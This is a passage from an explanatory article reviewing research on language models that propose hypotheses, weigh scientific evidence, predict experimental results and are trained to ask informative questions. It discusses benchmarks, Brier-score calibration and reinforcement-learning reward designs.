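| Language model alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Equation-fitting program that doesn't choose experiments | 33% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Classical Bayesian experimental design | 78% | 19% | 0% | 32% |
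| LLM-AutoSciLab | 56% | 22% | 43% | 35% |

The overall scores don't seem to cover the same tasks. LLM-AutoSciLab's percentages correspond to 20 successes in 57 tasks, 21 of them hard, while those for classical design correspond to 12 successes in 38 tasks, only three of them hard. On the easy and medium tasks together, classical design would have found 12 of 35 equations and LLM-AutoSciLab 11 of 36. LLM-AutoSciLab's lead therefore depends on the hard tasks, and a method that solves 43% of hard tasks, LLM-AutoSciLab's apparent rate, would still fail all three nearly a fifth of the time.

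Still, there is good reason to expect an advantage on hard tasks. Many of them use mechanisms that aren't in the standard library. Classical design chooses among equations that somebody has already listed, while a language model can add new ones.

The genetics results are more convincing. LLM-AutoSciLab recovered the entire network in 31% of tasks, compared with 7% for the best alternative, although the alternatives didn't include classical Bayesian design. When Kabra and colleagues removed the rule that chooses experiments by disagreement, performance fell substantially in both parts of ActiveSciBench and on a separate physics benchmark. This is the best evidence that the choice of experiments, and not only the language model's hypotheses, contributes to the system's success.

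### Letting a program judge the equations

Bayesian Model Discovery, by Yuh and colleagues, has the program do more of the work. It scores experiments for information about both the equation and its parameters, and keeps up to 12 candidate equations. After each experiment, the program estimates a range of plausible parameters for each candidate and calculates how well the candidate explains the data. The language model receives these results, including where each equation's predictions differ from the data, and proposes three more equations.

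Yuh and colleagues compared their system with LLM-AutoSciLab on four benchmarks, using Claude Opus 5.5 for both and hiding the variable names. Their system had the lowest final prediction error on all four. On three of them, it sometimes settled on exactly the right form of equation, while LLM-AutoSciLab never did. This criterion is strict, though, and on the physics benchmark LLM-AutoSciLab often missed it by choosing a broader equation that includes the right one as a special case, which is a much smaller mistake than choosing a wrong one.

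A separate experiment tested whether the program judges equations better than the language model does. In each of 217 runs, the researchers collected 20 measurements at random and listed 12 equations, including the true one. The table shows how often the program and the model each picked the true equation.

| Simulated system | Claude Opus 5.5 | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme reactions | 89 of 90 | 87 of 90 |
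| Ecological and statistical processes | 5 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| Forces and motion | 15 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Altered physical laws | 63 of 70 | 55 of 70 |

Overall, the program was right 85% of the time and the language model 79%, but the language model did better on altered physical laws and about as well on enzymes. It may have done better on the physical laws because it recognized the kind of equation that physicists tend to write. When the two judges disagree, running another experiment before trusting either would be sensible.

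The program's advantage in prediction was clearer. When it chose the equation and fitted the parameters, the average error was less than a quarter of what it was when the language model predicted results directly. So a strong recent model still benefits from a separate calculation, even though GPT-5 gained little from one in Battleship. Fitting an equation to noisy numbers is harder to do in words than choosing a sensible yes-or-no question.

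### Comparing a system with human experimenters

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* tests whether such a system investigates the way people do, using Zendo, a game in which players build arrangements of colored shapes and learn whether each one follows a hidden rule. In an earlier study, people tried seven arrangements and then judged whether eight new ones followed the rule. The system did the same, with GPT-4 writing possible rules and proposing arrangements for a program to score.

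The system's judgments matched people's more closely than did those of a model psychologists had designed for this game. Like people, it was more accurate on arrangements that broke the rule than on ones that followed it, a pattern GPT-4 didn't show on its own. But the system resembled people less when it was given enough extra computing.

These measure how closely the system resembles people, so they don't show that it chose better experiments than people did. Some human habits would be a drawback in a system meant to settle disputes. When people see the numbers 30, 31 and 33, followed by 24, 21, 36 and 39, they tend to conclude that the category is numbers around 30. If 31 comes second to last, they tend to conclude that it is multiples of three. The evidence is the same, and by Bayes' rule its order shouldn't matter. The system reproduces this effect because it keeps only a small pool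 of hypotheses, and early evidence influences which ones are in it. Anyone using such a system on a real dispute could run it several times with the evidence in different orders to see whether the conclusion changes.

### When the true explanation is missing

Suppose interference from a neighbor's equipment is causing Ana and Ben's stalls, but the list contains only a failing router and an overloaded line. After five films in a row played smoothly over the cable, the program would assign a 99.8% probability to the failing router. No further test could score more than 0.02 bits, so the program would rank borrowing a second router as nearly worthless, even though that test would expose the mistake.

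Adding hypotheses as results come in helps. If every hypothesis on the list makes a result improbable, the list is probably missing one. In one of Yuh and colleagues' runs, none of the initial equations had the right form. The language model proposed an equation that did after nine observations, and that equation soon became the leading candidate. They also found that final predictions were worst when the language model saw neither how well each equation was doing nor where it failed.

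That warning wouldn't appear in Ana and Ben's case, where films playing smoothly over the cable fits well with a failing router. Sometimes the system can't express the right answer. In 12 of the 84 main runs by Yuh and colleagues, the right equation used a function that their system didn't allow, so the system couldn't have found it with any amount of evidence.

### When the probabilities are wrong

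A program that picks the highest score is also likely to pick a test that the model has overrated. Suppose a model doesn't account for films also stalling on an overloaded line, and gives Ana's wireless test probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.8. The test's score rises from 0.014 bits to 0.30, which puts it ahead of the cable test. The same error also distorts the conclusion, because a stalled film would move an undecided person to 75% for the router instead of 53%. The more candidate tests a model proposes, the more chances there are for an overrated one to get the highest score.

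How useful a model's probabilities are depends on what it is asked to estimate. Choudhury and colleagues asked the model how likely a yes would be if the person were, for example, Elvis Presley. When they instead asked how likely each person would be after a yes, the average success rate fell from 71% to 42%. A yes-or-no question has only a few possible answers, but the number of possible people is enormous, and the models kept returning to a few famous names.

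Their method of discarding hypotheses would also need changing for a dispute like Ana and Ben's. Ana's explanation gives a smooth film a probability of 0.7, and Ben's gives it 0.2. Neither is below the cutoff, so both hypotheses would survive a smooth film with equal weight, and the result would not help the system choose between them. If Ben's probability were 0.19, a single smooth film would permanently eliminate his explanation. This crude rule works in Twenty Questions because most answers are nearly certain once the person is known. For noisy experiments, the program should adjust each hypothesis's probability by Bayes' rule, as the Battleship system and Bayesian Model Discovery do.

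Ana and Ben could avoid much of this trouble by using the model only to suggest explanations and tests, and agreeing between themselves on the probabilities.

### Computing cost

With 15 hypotheses and 15 questions, the program needs 225 sets of answer probabilities for each turn. Choudhury and colleagues found that 100 animal games with one model took 2 hours and 29 minutes, or about a minute and a half per game, compared with 26 minutes in total for plain prompting. That delay could be annoying in a conversation but hardly matters if each experiment takes a week. The reversed version, which estimates probabilities for people instead of answers, took over 41 hours.

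The computation required is a more serious obstacle to planning several tests ahead, and all these systems choose only the next one. To plan two questions ahead, the program would have to score 15 follow-up questions for each possible answer to each of the 15 first questions. With yes-or-no answers, that is about 30 times as much work.

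## Training a model to weigh evidence and predict results

A program that scores tests can't fix bad probabilities from a language model. To choose a test well, the program needs accurate estimates of how likely each result is and how far each result would move belief in the hypothesis. Developers can train a model to make both estimates if they have enough experiments with known results.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues at the company Edison Scientific used published biology to train models to weigh evidence and predict results. They built a benchmark called EDB-Bio and trained a family of models called Ibis0 on it. They described the work in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, published in October 2026.

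### Judging a hypothesis from related experiments

EDB-Bio has 96,000 hypotheses for training and another 6,000 for testing, divided equally among three fields:

- *Drug responses.* A drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in a particular line of cancer cells.
- *Gene dependency.* A line of cancer cells needs a particular gene in order to grow.
- *Genetic associations.* A genetic variant raises or lowers a human trait.

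A real experiment has tested each hypothesis directly, but the model doesn't see the result. It has to judge the hypothesis from up to 16 other experiments, some closely related and some deliberately irrelevant.

One hypothesis was that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of colorectal cancer cells. An Ibis0 model was given seven experimental results. The same drug had raised the gene's activity in two other cell lines, and the other five experiments used different drugs and showed no clear effect. The model gave the hypothesis a 20% chance of being true. In the hidden experiment, the drug raised the gene's activity, so the hypothesis was false.

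### A score that rewards honest probabilities

The Brier score for that forecast is 0.04, the squared difference between 0.2 and the outcome, 0. The training reward is one minus the Brier score, or 0.96.

The square matters because it makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating the true probability. If a hypothesis has a chance q of being true and the model says p, the average penalty is

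$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The model can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q. Suppose the router is failing, so that a film plays smoothly over the cable with probability 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21, a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25, and a forecast of 1 has 0.30. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of the squared gap, a forecast of 0.7 would average 0.42 and a forecast of 1 would average 0.30, so training would teach the model to exaggerate.

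Even a proper scoring rule can reward exaggeration in a single case. If a film does play smoothly, a prediction of 0.9 scores better than 0.7, even if the model's actual estimate was 0.7. Honest estimates score best only on average over many similar cases, so this kind of training needs thousands of settled hypotheses.

Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. They trained two by reinforcement learning on the Brier reward, one that gives a probability immediately and one that reasons in writing first. The third, which they call the classifier, produces a number directly instead of writing text. They trained it on another strictly proper scoring rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

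### Good rankings, poor probabilities

The table compares the trained models with Qwen3 before training and with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which the researchers tested in July 2026. The second column gives the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a random true hypothesis than to a random false one. The third gives the average gap between the probability a model stated and how often hypotheses given that probability were true.

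| Model | Brier score | Ranks true above false | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.250 | 50% | 0 points |
| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.334 | 66% | 31 points |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 74% | 26 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% | 24 points |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 73% | 3 points |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 77% | 3 points |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 82% | 7 points |

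The two leading models ranked hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%, by more than the margin of error. The paper calls the scores comparable to that baseline, which understates the gap. Opus 5 did beat the baseline on genetic associations, with a score of 0.202.

The models' main fault was giving probabilities that were too low, and the benchmark's design may explain part of it. Only about 9% of the measurements in the drug data show a significant effect, but half of the benchmark's hypotheses are true by design. If a model starts from odds of 1 to 10 and sees evidence that favors the hypothesis by a factor of ten, it should give a probability of 50%. With even starting odds, the same evidence would justify 91%. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

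A simple correction helped much more. For each field, the researchers fitted a two-parameter adjustment to a model's probabilities on half of the test hypotheses, then applied it to the other half. This lowered Opus 5's score to 0.200 and GPT-5.6-Sol's to 0.206, about level with the two Ibis0 models that answer in text. With the same correction, the classifier scored 0.171. Most of the original gap therefore came from how the probabilities were scaled, and only the classifier was still clearly better at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

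Part of that lead has little to do with weighing evidence. On genetic associations, the classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before it received any results, and 16 results added only five points. It was mostly using what it had learned beforehand. More than half of the test measurements in that field had appeared as evidence during training, but removing the overlapping cases hardly changed the scores, so memorization isn't the main explanation. On gene dependency, the classifier started near 50% and gained 18 points, which is better evidence that it used the results.

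### Overreacting to each result

Igoe and colleagues also revealed the results one at a time and checked whether each change in a model's probability was the right size. If a result raises a model's log-odds by one bit, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be twice what they would be after a result that left the model's probability unchanged. They summarized this with a slope, which is 1 if the changes are the right size on average and lower if the model overreacts.

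Every model had a slope below 1. For Qwen3 with immediate answers it was 0.13, so its shifts were about eight times too large. At that rate, a model that jumps from 50% to 97% should have moved only to about 61%. The immediate-answer version of Ibis0 had a slope of 0.89, close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41, and the slopes of the two leading models were between 0.13 and 0.89.

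A model can give probabilities that are too low and still overreact to new evidence. It might start at 10% when 50% is right, then move to 40% after a result that justified an increase of only a few percentage points.

The 0.89 looks better than it is because the calculation leaves out every case where a result didn't change the stated probability, which was 68% of cases for the immediate-answer Ibis0. If some of those results should have changed the probability, the model underreacted in a way the slope doesn't measure. The figures for the other models that answer in text may overstate how much they overreact, because the researchers sampled each answer only once, and random variation between samples looks like overreaction. The classifier gives the same answer every time, so its 0.41 doesn't have this problem.

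Another check was whether shifts add up. The researchers showed a model one supportive result, then the same result with the effect reversed, and then both together. If the two results are independent, the combined shift should equal the sum of the separate ones. Qwen3 missed by 2.5 bits, the classifier by 1.4, and the other two Ibis0 models by about 0.3. GPT-5.6-Sol missed by less than 0.1 without this training. The standard is a little strict, though, because a careful scientist who saw one experiment give two opposite results might distrust both.

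### Training in two fields and testing in a third

The domain of a live dispute will often be one that the model never trained on. To see what carries over, Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third. These are its Brier scores on the field left out:

| Field left out | Before training | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug responses | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
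| Gene dependency | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

Training on other fields helped every time, but gene dependency was the only field where the classifier beat a constant prediction of 50%. The classifier kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones.

Even the calibration result may not generalize to other fields. In each of the three fields tested, half the hypotheses were true, so the classifier could have learned to center its answers on 50%. In a new field where one hypothesis in ten is true, doing the same would make its probabilities much too high. A fourth field with a different proportion of true hypotheses would have been a better test.

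### Learning to update by imitation

Training with a proper scoring rule requires only the final outcomes. If the right probability at each step can also be calculated, a model can learn by copying it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*. In their main task, a model recommends flights to a simulated user over several rounds and is told after each round which flight the user preferred. Models without this training improved much less from round to round than they would have by following Bayes' rule.

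Researchers fine-tuned models to imitate a program that recommends flights using Bayes' rule. Early on, the program often recommends the wrong flight because it has little evidence about whether the user cares more about price or travel time. Models trained on its recommendations still did better than models trained on the flights the user preferred, and the improvement carried over to other recommendation tasks, including shopping.

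This is probably because an answer key contains information the model couldn't have had. After one smooth film, the answer in the key might be "router", while the evidence justifies 78% confidence in that answer. A model trained on the program's answers can learn how much to infer from what it has seen, instead of learning to guess as it would from the key.

This method works only where someone can write down the outcome model. A programmer can do that for simulated travelers because the programmer invented their preferences. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) bases its training on probabilistic programs, which describe in code how uncertain data could arise. But nobody has a program that gives the correct probability that belumosudil affects SGMS2, so for real experiments developers have to rely on outcomes.

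### Predicting the results of experiments on people

So far the models have judged hypotheses from results they could see, but choosing a test also means predicting results that don't exist yet. The largest trials of this are in social science. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Nature, 2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulate many different respondents, and compared its answers across the conditions of each experiment.

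The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of experiments. The correlation stayed high for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone doesn't explain it. In a second collection, made up of 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

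Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, had found much the same for a single large experiment. GPT-4's forecasts correlated 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the forecasts of GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor.

A high correlation means that a model puts effects in roughly the right order, but the predicted sizes can still be wrong. GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects, as the economist Steve Bickley notes in an account of the Nature study. Such an error could ruin a test between two theories. Suppose that under one theory a message raises support for a policy, and under the other it has no effect. The model predicts a rise of four points under the first theory, when the right prediction is two. A survey then measures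 a rise of two points, with a standard error of one. Because this is halfway between zero and four, it would seem to favor neither theory. With the right prediction, it would multiply the odds in favor of the first theory by 7.4. The researchers would also have planned to survey too few people, since detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many.

Models are also worse at predicting interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, and disputes often depend on these. *The AI interviewer* describes a project in which GPT-4 simulated 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. The dispute over goal setting was resolved by an interaction, since taking part helped only by comparison with a curt instruction. A model that misses about half of such effects would be unreliable at predicting that kind of experiment.

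These forecasts will probably also be less useful in a real disagreement, because people argue over experiments whose results are hard to predict, while a collection of ordinary studies contains many that are easy. Each forecast is also a single prediction of what will happen, whereas choosing a test requires a prediction under each hypothesis. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, so two people using a model this way should probably write down their own predictions first.

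### Choosing the next experiment

Igoe and colleagues put the two skills together. For 512 test hypotheses in each field, they hid the results of 16 related experiments and had different methods choose which to reveal. In the method that did best, a program estimates each candidate's expected information gain in four steps:

1. The classifier gives the probability that the candidate experiment will support the hypothesis it directly tests. This might be that the same drug lowers the same gene's activity in a different cell line.
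2. A simulator writes one imaginary result that supports that hypothesis and one that doesn't. The simulator is another copy of Qwen3, fine-tuned on 180,000 real experiments and their outcomes.
3. The classifier reads each imaginary result and gives a new probability for the main hypothesis.
4. The program computes the expected information gain from the two cases, weighted by the probability from step 1.

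Suppose the main hypothesis has a 50% probability and a candidate experiment has a 40% chance of a supportive result. If a supportive result would raise the hypothesis to 80% and an unsupportive one would lower it to 30%, the expected information gain is about 0.18 bits. As a shortcut, the program generates only two hypothetical results per experiment, while the standard method would sample many. It still needs about 80 model calls to compare 16 candidates.

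The first experiment each method chose gave this much information on average:

| Method of choosing | Information gained |
|---|---|
| Program, with simulated results | 0.155 bits |
| Program, with real results borrowed from the training data | 0.131 bits |
| Best of the models that simply named an experiment | 0.062 bits |
| Random choice | 0.023 bits |

The paper's main claim, that its method extracts about 2.5 times as much information as the best leading model, comes from dividing 0.155 by 0.062. The comparison favors the program because the same classifier supplied the probabilities for choosing experiments and measured the information gained. The program picked experiments whose results it predicted would change the classifier's probabilities, while Opus 5 could not predict what would change them. The classifier also tends to overreact, with a slope of 0.41, so the measured gains in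 bits are probably too high.

The probability the classifier gives to the correct answer, scored in bits, is a better measure because results that lower that probability count against the method. By this measure, the program needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach the same level, but it was only slightly ahead of Opus 5. On drug responses, the program and the leading models were statistically tied even by this measure.

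Ibis0 did no better than the other models when the researchers asked it to name an experiment directly. They conclude that calibration helped only when a program calculated the information gain explicitly. Their experiment can't show how much the calibration contributed, because one combination is missing:

| | Model names an experiment | Program calculates information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | At most 0.062 bits | Not tested |
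| Ibis0 | At most 0.062 bits | 0.155 bits |

The missing run could use Opus 5's probabilities, with the two-number correction, and a separate model to measure the results. If the program chose about as well with those probabilities, most of the benefit would come from the calculation, and training a special model to weigh evidence might be unnecessary.

Ibis0's poor direct choices are less surprising given that its training rewarded it only for stating probabilities, not for picking experiments. A developer who wants a model to choose experiments well without a program's help will probably have to reward the choice itself.

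## Training a model to ask the most informative question

A developer can train a language model to choose good tests by scoring every test it proposes and reinforcing the best ones. Calculating information gain takes a lot of computation, but this happens during training, so the trained model can ask its question immediately, without a program to compare the alternatives. Researchers call this amortizing the calculation, because the work done in training is spread over every later use. Nearly all of this research uses guessing games, in which the model asks questions to identify something hidden.

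### Three ways to reward a question

Suppose the hidden thing is a horse, a cow, a trout or a shark, all equally likely. The model may ask two yes-or-no questions and must then name the animal. A developer could base the reward for its first question on:

- *Success at the end.* Every question in the game earns 1 if the model names the right animal and 0 if it doesn't.
- *The rise in the probability of the true answer.* If the reply takes the true animal from 25% to 50%, its probability has doubled and the question earns one bit.
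- *Expected information gain.* The question earns the average reduction in uncertainty over all the possible animals and replies, whichever animal is actually hidden.

| First question | Chance of winning with good play afterwards | Rise if it is the horse | Rise if it is another animal | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it live in water? | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Is it the horse? | 75% | 2 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.81 bits |
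| Is it alive? | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer ultimately wants the model to guess right, but the result of a game is weak evidence of how good any one question was. For example, the model might ask in one game whether the animal lives in water, waste its second question and guess wrong. In another game it might waste its first question on "Is it alive?", ask about water second and guess right. Rewarding correct guesses would then make the model less likely to open with the question about water and more likely to open with "Is it alive?" Such errors average out over enough games, but training takes longer.

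The rise in probability gives each question its own score, but that score depends on luck. When the animal is the horse, guessing it outright earns twice as much as asking about water. When it is one of the other three, the same guess earns only 0.42 bits. The average over all four animals is 0.81 bits, which is exactly the question's expected information gain. This is true of any question x, as long as the probabilities are right:

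$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(\text{true answer} \mid \text{reply to } x)}{P(\text{true answer})}\right]$$

Expected information gain is therefore the same reward with the luck averaged out. It requires a list of possible answers and an outcome model but, unlike the other two rewards, it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. That could be an advantage in a real dispute, where people are still trying to find the right answer.

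### How the rewards developed

Researchers trained programs to choose experiments before they tried it with language models. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, give the example of a political survey that adapts to each respondent, who won't wait while a computer works out the next question. Their neural network practices on simulated experiments beforehand and then picks each new one in milliseconds. Training maximizes the information expected from the whole sequence:

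$$\text{total information} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{truth})}{P(\text{record})}\right]$$

Here the record means all the experiments, each chosen by the network, and their results. The formula compares the record's probability given the truth with its average probability over every possibility. A program estimates that average from the truth and some randomly drawn alternatives. With three alternatives, the resulting estimate of information can't exceed two bits, which is just enough to tell four animals apart, so a long series of experiments needs many more alternatives.

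Foster and colleagues use the problem of cutting a line into three equal pieces to explain why the whole sequence matters. Someone who makes the best single cut first will cut in the middle, and then has to cut one of the halves. The best pair of cuts is at one third and two thirds. Their method requires a formula for the probability of each result.

In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) trained a language model to ask questions with higher information gain. Llama 2-Chat 7B wrote questions about sets of eight things, such as four birds and four fruits, and labeled which of the eight would get a yes. The researchers paired questions that split a set evenly with questions worth less than 0.8 bits, then trained the model on 55,000 pairs to make the better question more likely and the worse one less likely. On new things from the same categories,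 the model won 69% of its games, up from 57%, and the games it won took 5.2 questions on average instead of 7.1. With celebrities, its success rate hardly changed, but the games it won were again shorter.

When Mazzaccara and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate the good questions, without bad ones for contrast, its success rate fell to 47%. They always gave the model the list of candidates, which makes the game much easier than if it had to think of them itself.

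*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) relied on success alone but used ten kinds of task, including Twenty Questions, Wordle, Battleship and murder mysteries. Its method, Paprika, has a model attempt each task many times, then raises the probability of its quickest wins relative to its failures and slow wins. Training on about 22,500 recorded attempts raised Llama 3.1 8B's average success rate by 47% of its original level.

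Some of this carried over to new tasks. After training on the other nine tasks, the model found the best-paying of several slot machines 62% of the time, up from 42%, but it improved very little at Mastermind. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reasonably good starting model, since a model that fails every attempt produces no successes to reinforce.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, added the rise in the probability of the true answer. In their method, ΔBelief-RL, the reward for turn t is

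$$r_t = r_{\text{end}} + \lambda \max\left(\log \frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\, 0\right) + r_{\text{penalty}}$$

where b_t is the probability that the model itself gives to the true answer after turn t. The first term rewards winning, and the last penalizes repetition, bad formatting and long games. These are the success rates of two small Qwen3 models on 433 hidden words that they hadn't trained on:

| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
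|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example games only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Reward for success added | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Reward for success and rising probability added | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion parameters, scored 14.4% without special training. The trained 4B model also outperformed its success-only counterpart by 28.5 percentage points on a murder mystery it had not been trained on.

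A weight λ of 0.1 worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 or above. The formula also ignores any fall in probability, which Auzina and colleagues found made training more stable. But if the probability of the true answer rises from 25% to 50%, falls back to 25% and rises to 50% again, the model earns two bits of reward for one bit of progress. The penalty for long games discourages this.

### Crediting each question separately

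The table above can't show how much the rising-probability reward contributed, because ΔBelief-RL also scored each turn separately, while the success-only version gave every question in a game the same score.

*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) isolates the effect of scoring each question separately. In its game, a model has to identify a secret number, usually between 1 and 100, by questioning clue-holders who each know something different, such as whether the number is odd or what it is divisible by. A program tracks which numbers are still possible, and the main reward for a question is the fraction of them it eliminates. The researchers trained the same 1.5B model with the same rewards in two ways. One version gave every question in a game the game's total reward. The other, ECHO, compared each question's reward with the rewards at the same turn in other attempts.

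| Model | Games solved | Questions that eliminated nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 8.0% | 38.6% |
| Same model, one score for the whole game | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| Same model, a score for each turn (ECHO) | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, untrained for the game | 43.1% | 25.4% |

ECHO's lead over Claude is within the margin of error, but its lead over the version with one score per game is much larger. The ECHO model also recovered better from mistakes, solving 32% of the games in which it had wasted at least one question, compared with 9% for the other version. In a separate building game, where a model must work out a structure from partners who each see one side of it, a 7B model trained with ECHO completed more structures than Claude Sonnet 5.

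Comparing the same turn across attempts is only an approximation. At turn five, one attempt may have two numbers left and another fifty. Even the best question can eliminate only one of the two, while a lucky guess could eliminate 49 of the fifty. Nath and colleagues accept this because replaying every position many times would take too much computation. The bigger limitation is that the method relies on a program counting the remaining numbers exactly, and nobody can count the remaining explanations of a surprising experiment.

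### Using the model's own beliefs

Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, reward expected information gain in an open game of Twenty Questions, where the model gets a category but no list. Their method, ASIG, starts from a partly played game and has the model continue it in eight different ways. It gives each continuation two rewards:

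- *Information.* The new question earns its expected information gain, which is between 0 and 1 bit. ASIG calculates this as BED-LLM does, from the model's own list of possible items and its own probabilities for the replies.
- *Winning soon.* Naming the item earns 5 and any other question earns −1, averaged over the new question and the next two, with later turns counting slightly less.

BED-LLM repeats the calculation for every question, while ASIG uses it only during training, so its trained model plays 25 to 36 times faster.

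The balance between the two rewards favors guessing. If a continuation names the item on its third question, the reward for winning is (−1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 5) / 2.71, or about 0.8. If it never names the item, that reward is −1. This gap of 1.8 is larger than the range of the information reward, so a poor question followed by a lucky guess can outscore an excellent question with no guess. Hartmann and colleagues left out the information reward for the first half of training because the models had rarely made specific guesses.

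ASIG more than doubled the success rate of a 7B Qwen2.5 model on animals and plants, two categories the model hadn't been trained on. The 14B model improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. ASIG did better than BED-LLM on animals at both sizes but worse on plants. BED-LLM's results were erratic, and on animals it did worse than the untrained 14B model.

After training, the 7B model made specific guesses earlier in the game, while the 14B model's guessing barely changed. Some of the 7B model's large gain may therefore come from guessing more readily. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the two rewards to future work.

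Relying on the model's own beliefs can also discourage useful questions. If the model considers only mammals when given the word "animal", asking whether the hidden animal is a mammal earns no reward, even though the answer could expose the gap in the model's beliefs. The same question can earn a different reward later in training, because each round changes the beliefs used to score the next.

### Training the reasoning with a separate outcome model

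*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by scoring questions outside the model during training. Its method, AR-BED, uses a fixed list of 200 animals. For each new question, GPT-5, a much stronger model, supplies the probability of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each animal. A program keeps a probability for every animal, updates it after each reply by Bayes' rule, and calculates the expected information gain of the next question.

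AR-BED also trains the model, a small open one called Gemma 4 E4B, to write out its reasoning before it asks a question. The reward reinforces the reasoning and the question together, and does not depend on winning the game. Training used 1,200 positions from games that GPT-5 had played, with eight attempts at each.

Without this training, the original Gemma model won fewer games when Kriz and colleagues let it reason first, in all four categories they tested: animals, plants, celebrities and countries. Choudhury and colleagues had found that reasoning helped on average in their tests of BED-LLM, so the effect probably depends on the model.

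After training, the reasoning model won more games than the original in every category. It identified 43% of animals and 41% of plants within 20 questions, but only 17% of celebrities. The result on plants is better evidence of a general skill than the result on animals, because the test animals were on the list of 200 that determined the model's rewards, even though it had never played a training game about them.

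AR-BED won more often than BED-LLM and ASIG on animals, plants and countries. On celebrities, it won about as often as ASIG when ASIG could reason before asking. AR-BED took 39 seconds per game, compared with about 40 minutes for BED-LLM. That ratio will vary with the equipment and software, since Choudhury and colleagues reported about a minute and a half per game for BED-LLM.

Kriz and colleagues left out ASIG's reward for winning to compare the information rewards alone, so their comparison doesn't show that AR-BED would beat ASIG as Hartmann and colleagues published it. Two differences between the methods remain: the separate outcome model and the training of the reasoning.

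A version of AR-BED that asks its question immediately helps separate the effect of the outcome model from that of trained reasoning. This version used GPT-5's probabilities and beat the original model on the animals category, while ASIG without reasoning didn't beat the original model. So a better outcome model seems to help by itself. But the immediate version did worse than the original model on plants, and only the version with trained reasoning improved in every category.

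Kriz and colleagues also compared rewarding a question's expected information gain with rewarding the gain it actually produced in each game, which depends partly on luck, such as guessing "horse" when the answer happens to be a horse. Rewarding the expected gain raised the success rate on animals from 34% to 43%, and it also did better on plants and countries. On celebrities, rewarding the actual gain did better, 23% to 17%, and nobody has explained why.

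### Training on too narrow a list

A separate outcome model can still give bad rewards if its list of answers leaves too much out. To test this, Kriz and colleagues trained one model with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals. Both models played games where the category was "animals".

The model trained on varied animals won 41% of its games, and the one trained only on mammals won 17%. When every animal on the list is a mammal, "Is it a mammal?" yields zero bits, so training gives the model no reason to ask it. The mammal-trained model did worse than the untrained one on animals that weren't mammals. More surprisingly, it also did worse than the model trained on varied animals when the animal was a mammal. Training on the varied list may have taught the model to notice more kinds of difference, which would help even among mammals.

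The hidden animals in the training games were also all mammals, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the list, but the practical lesson is the same either way. A longer list also helped, mostly outside the training domain. Going from 100 varied animals to 200 raised success on animals by only two percentage points, but on plants from 28% to 41%.

For Ana and Ben, a list restricted to router faults would have a similar effect. Training would favor tests that distinguish a bad antenna from bad software, and the cable test, which distinguishes a router fault from a line fault, would look worthless.

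### Questions that pay off later

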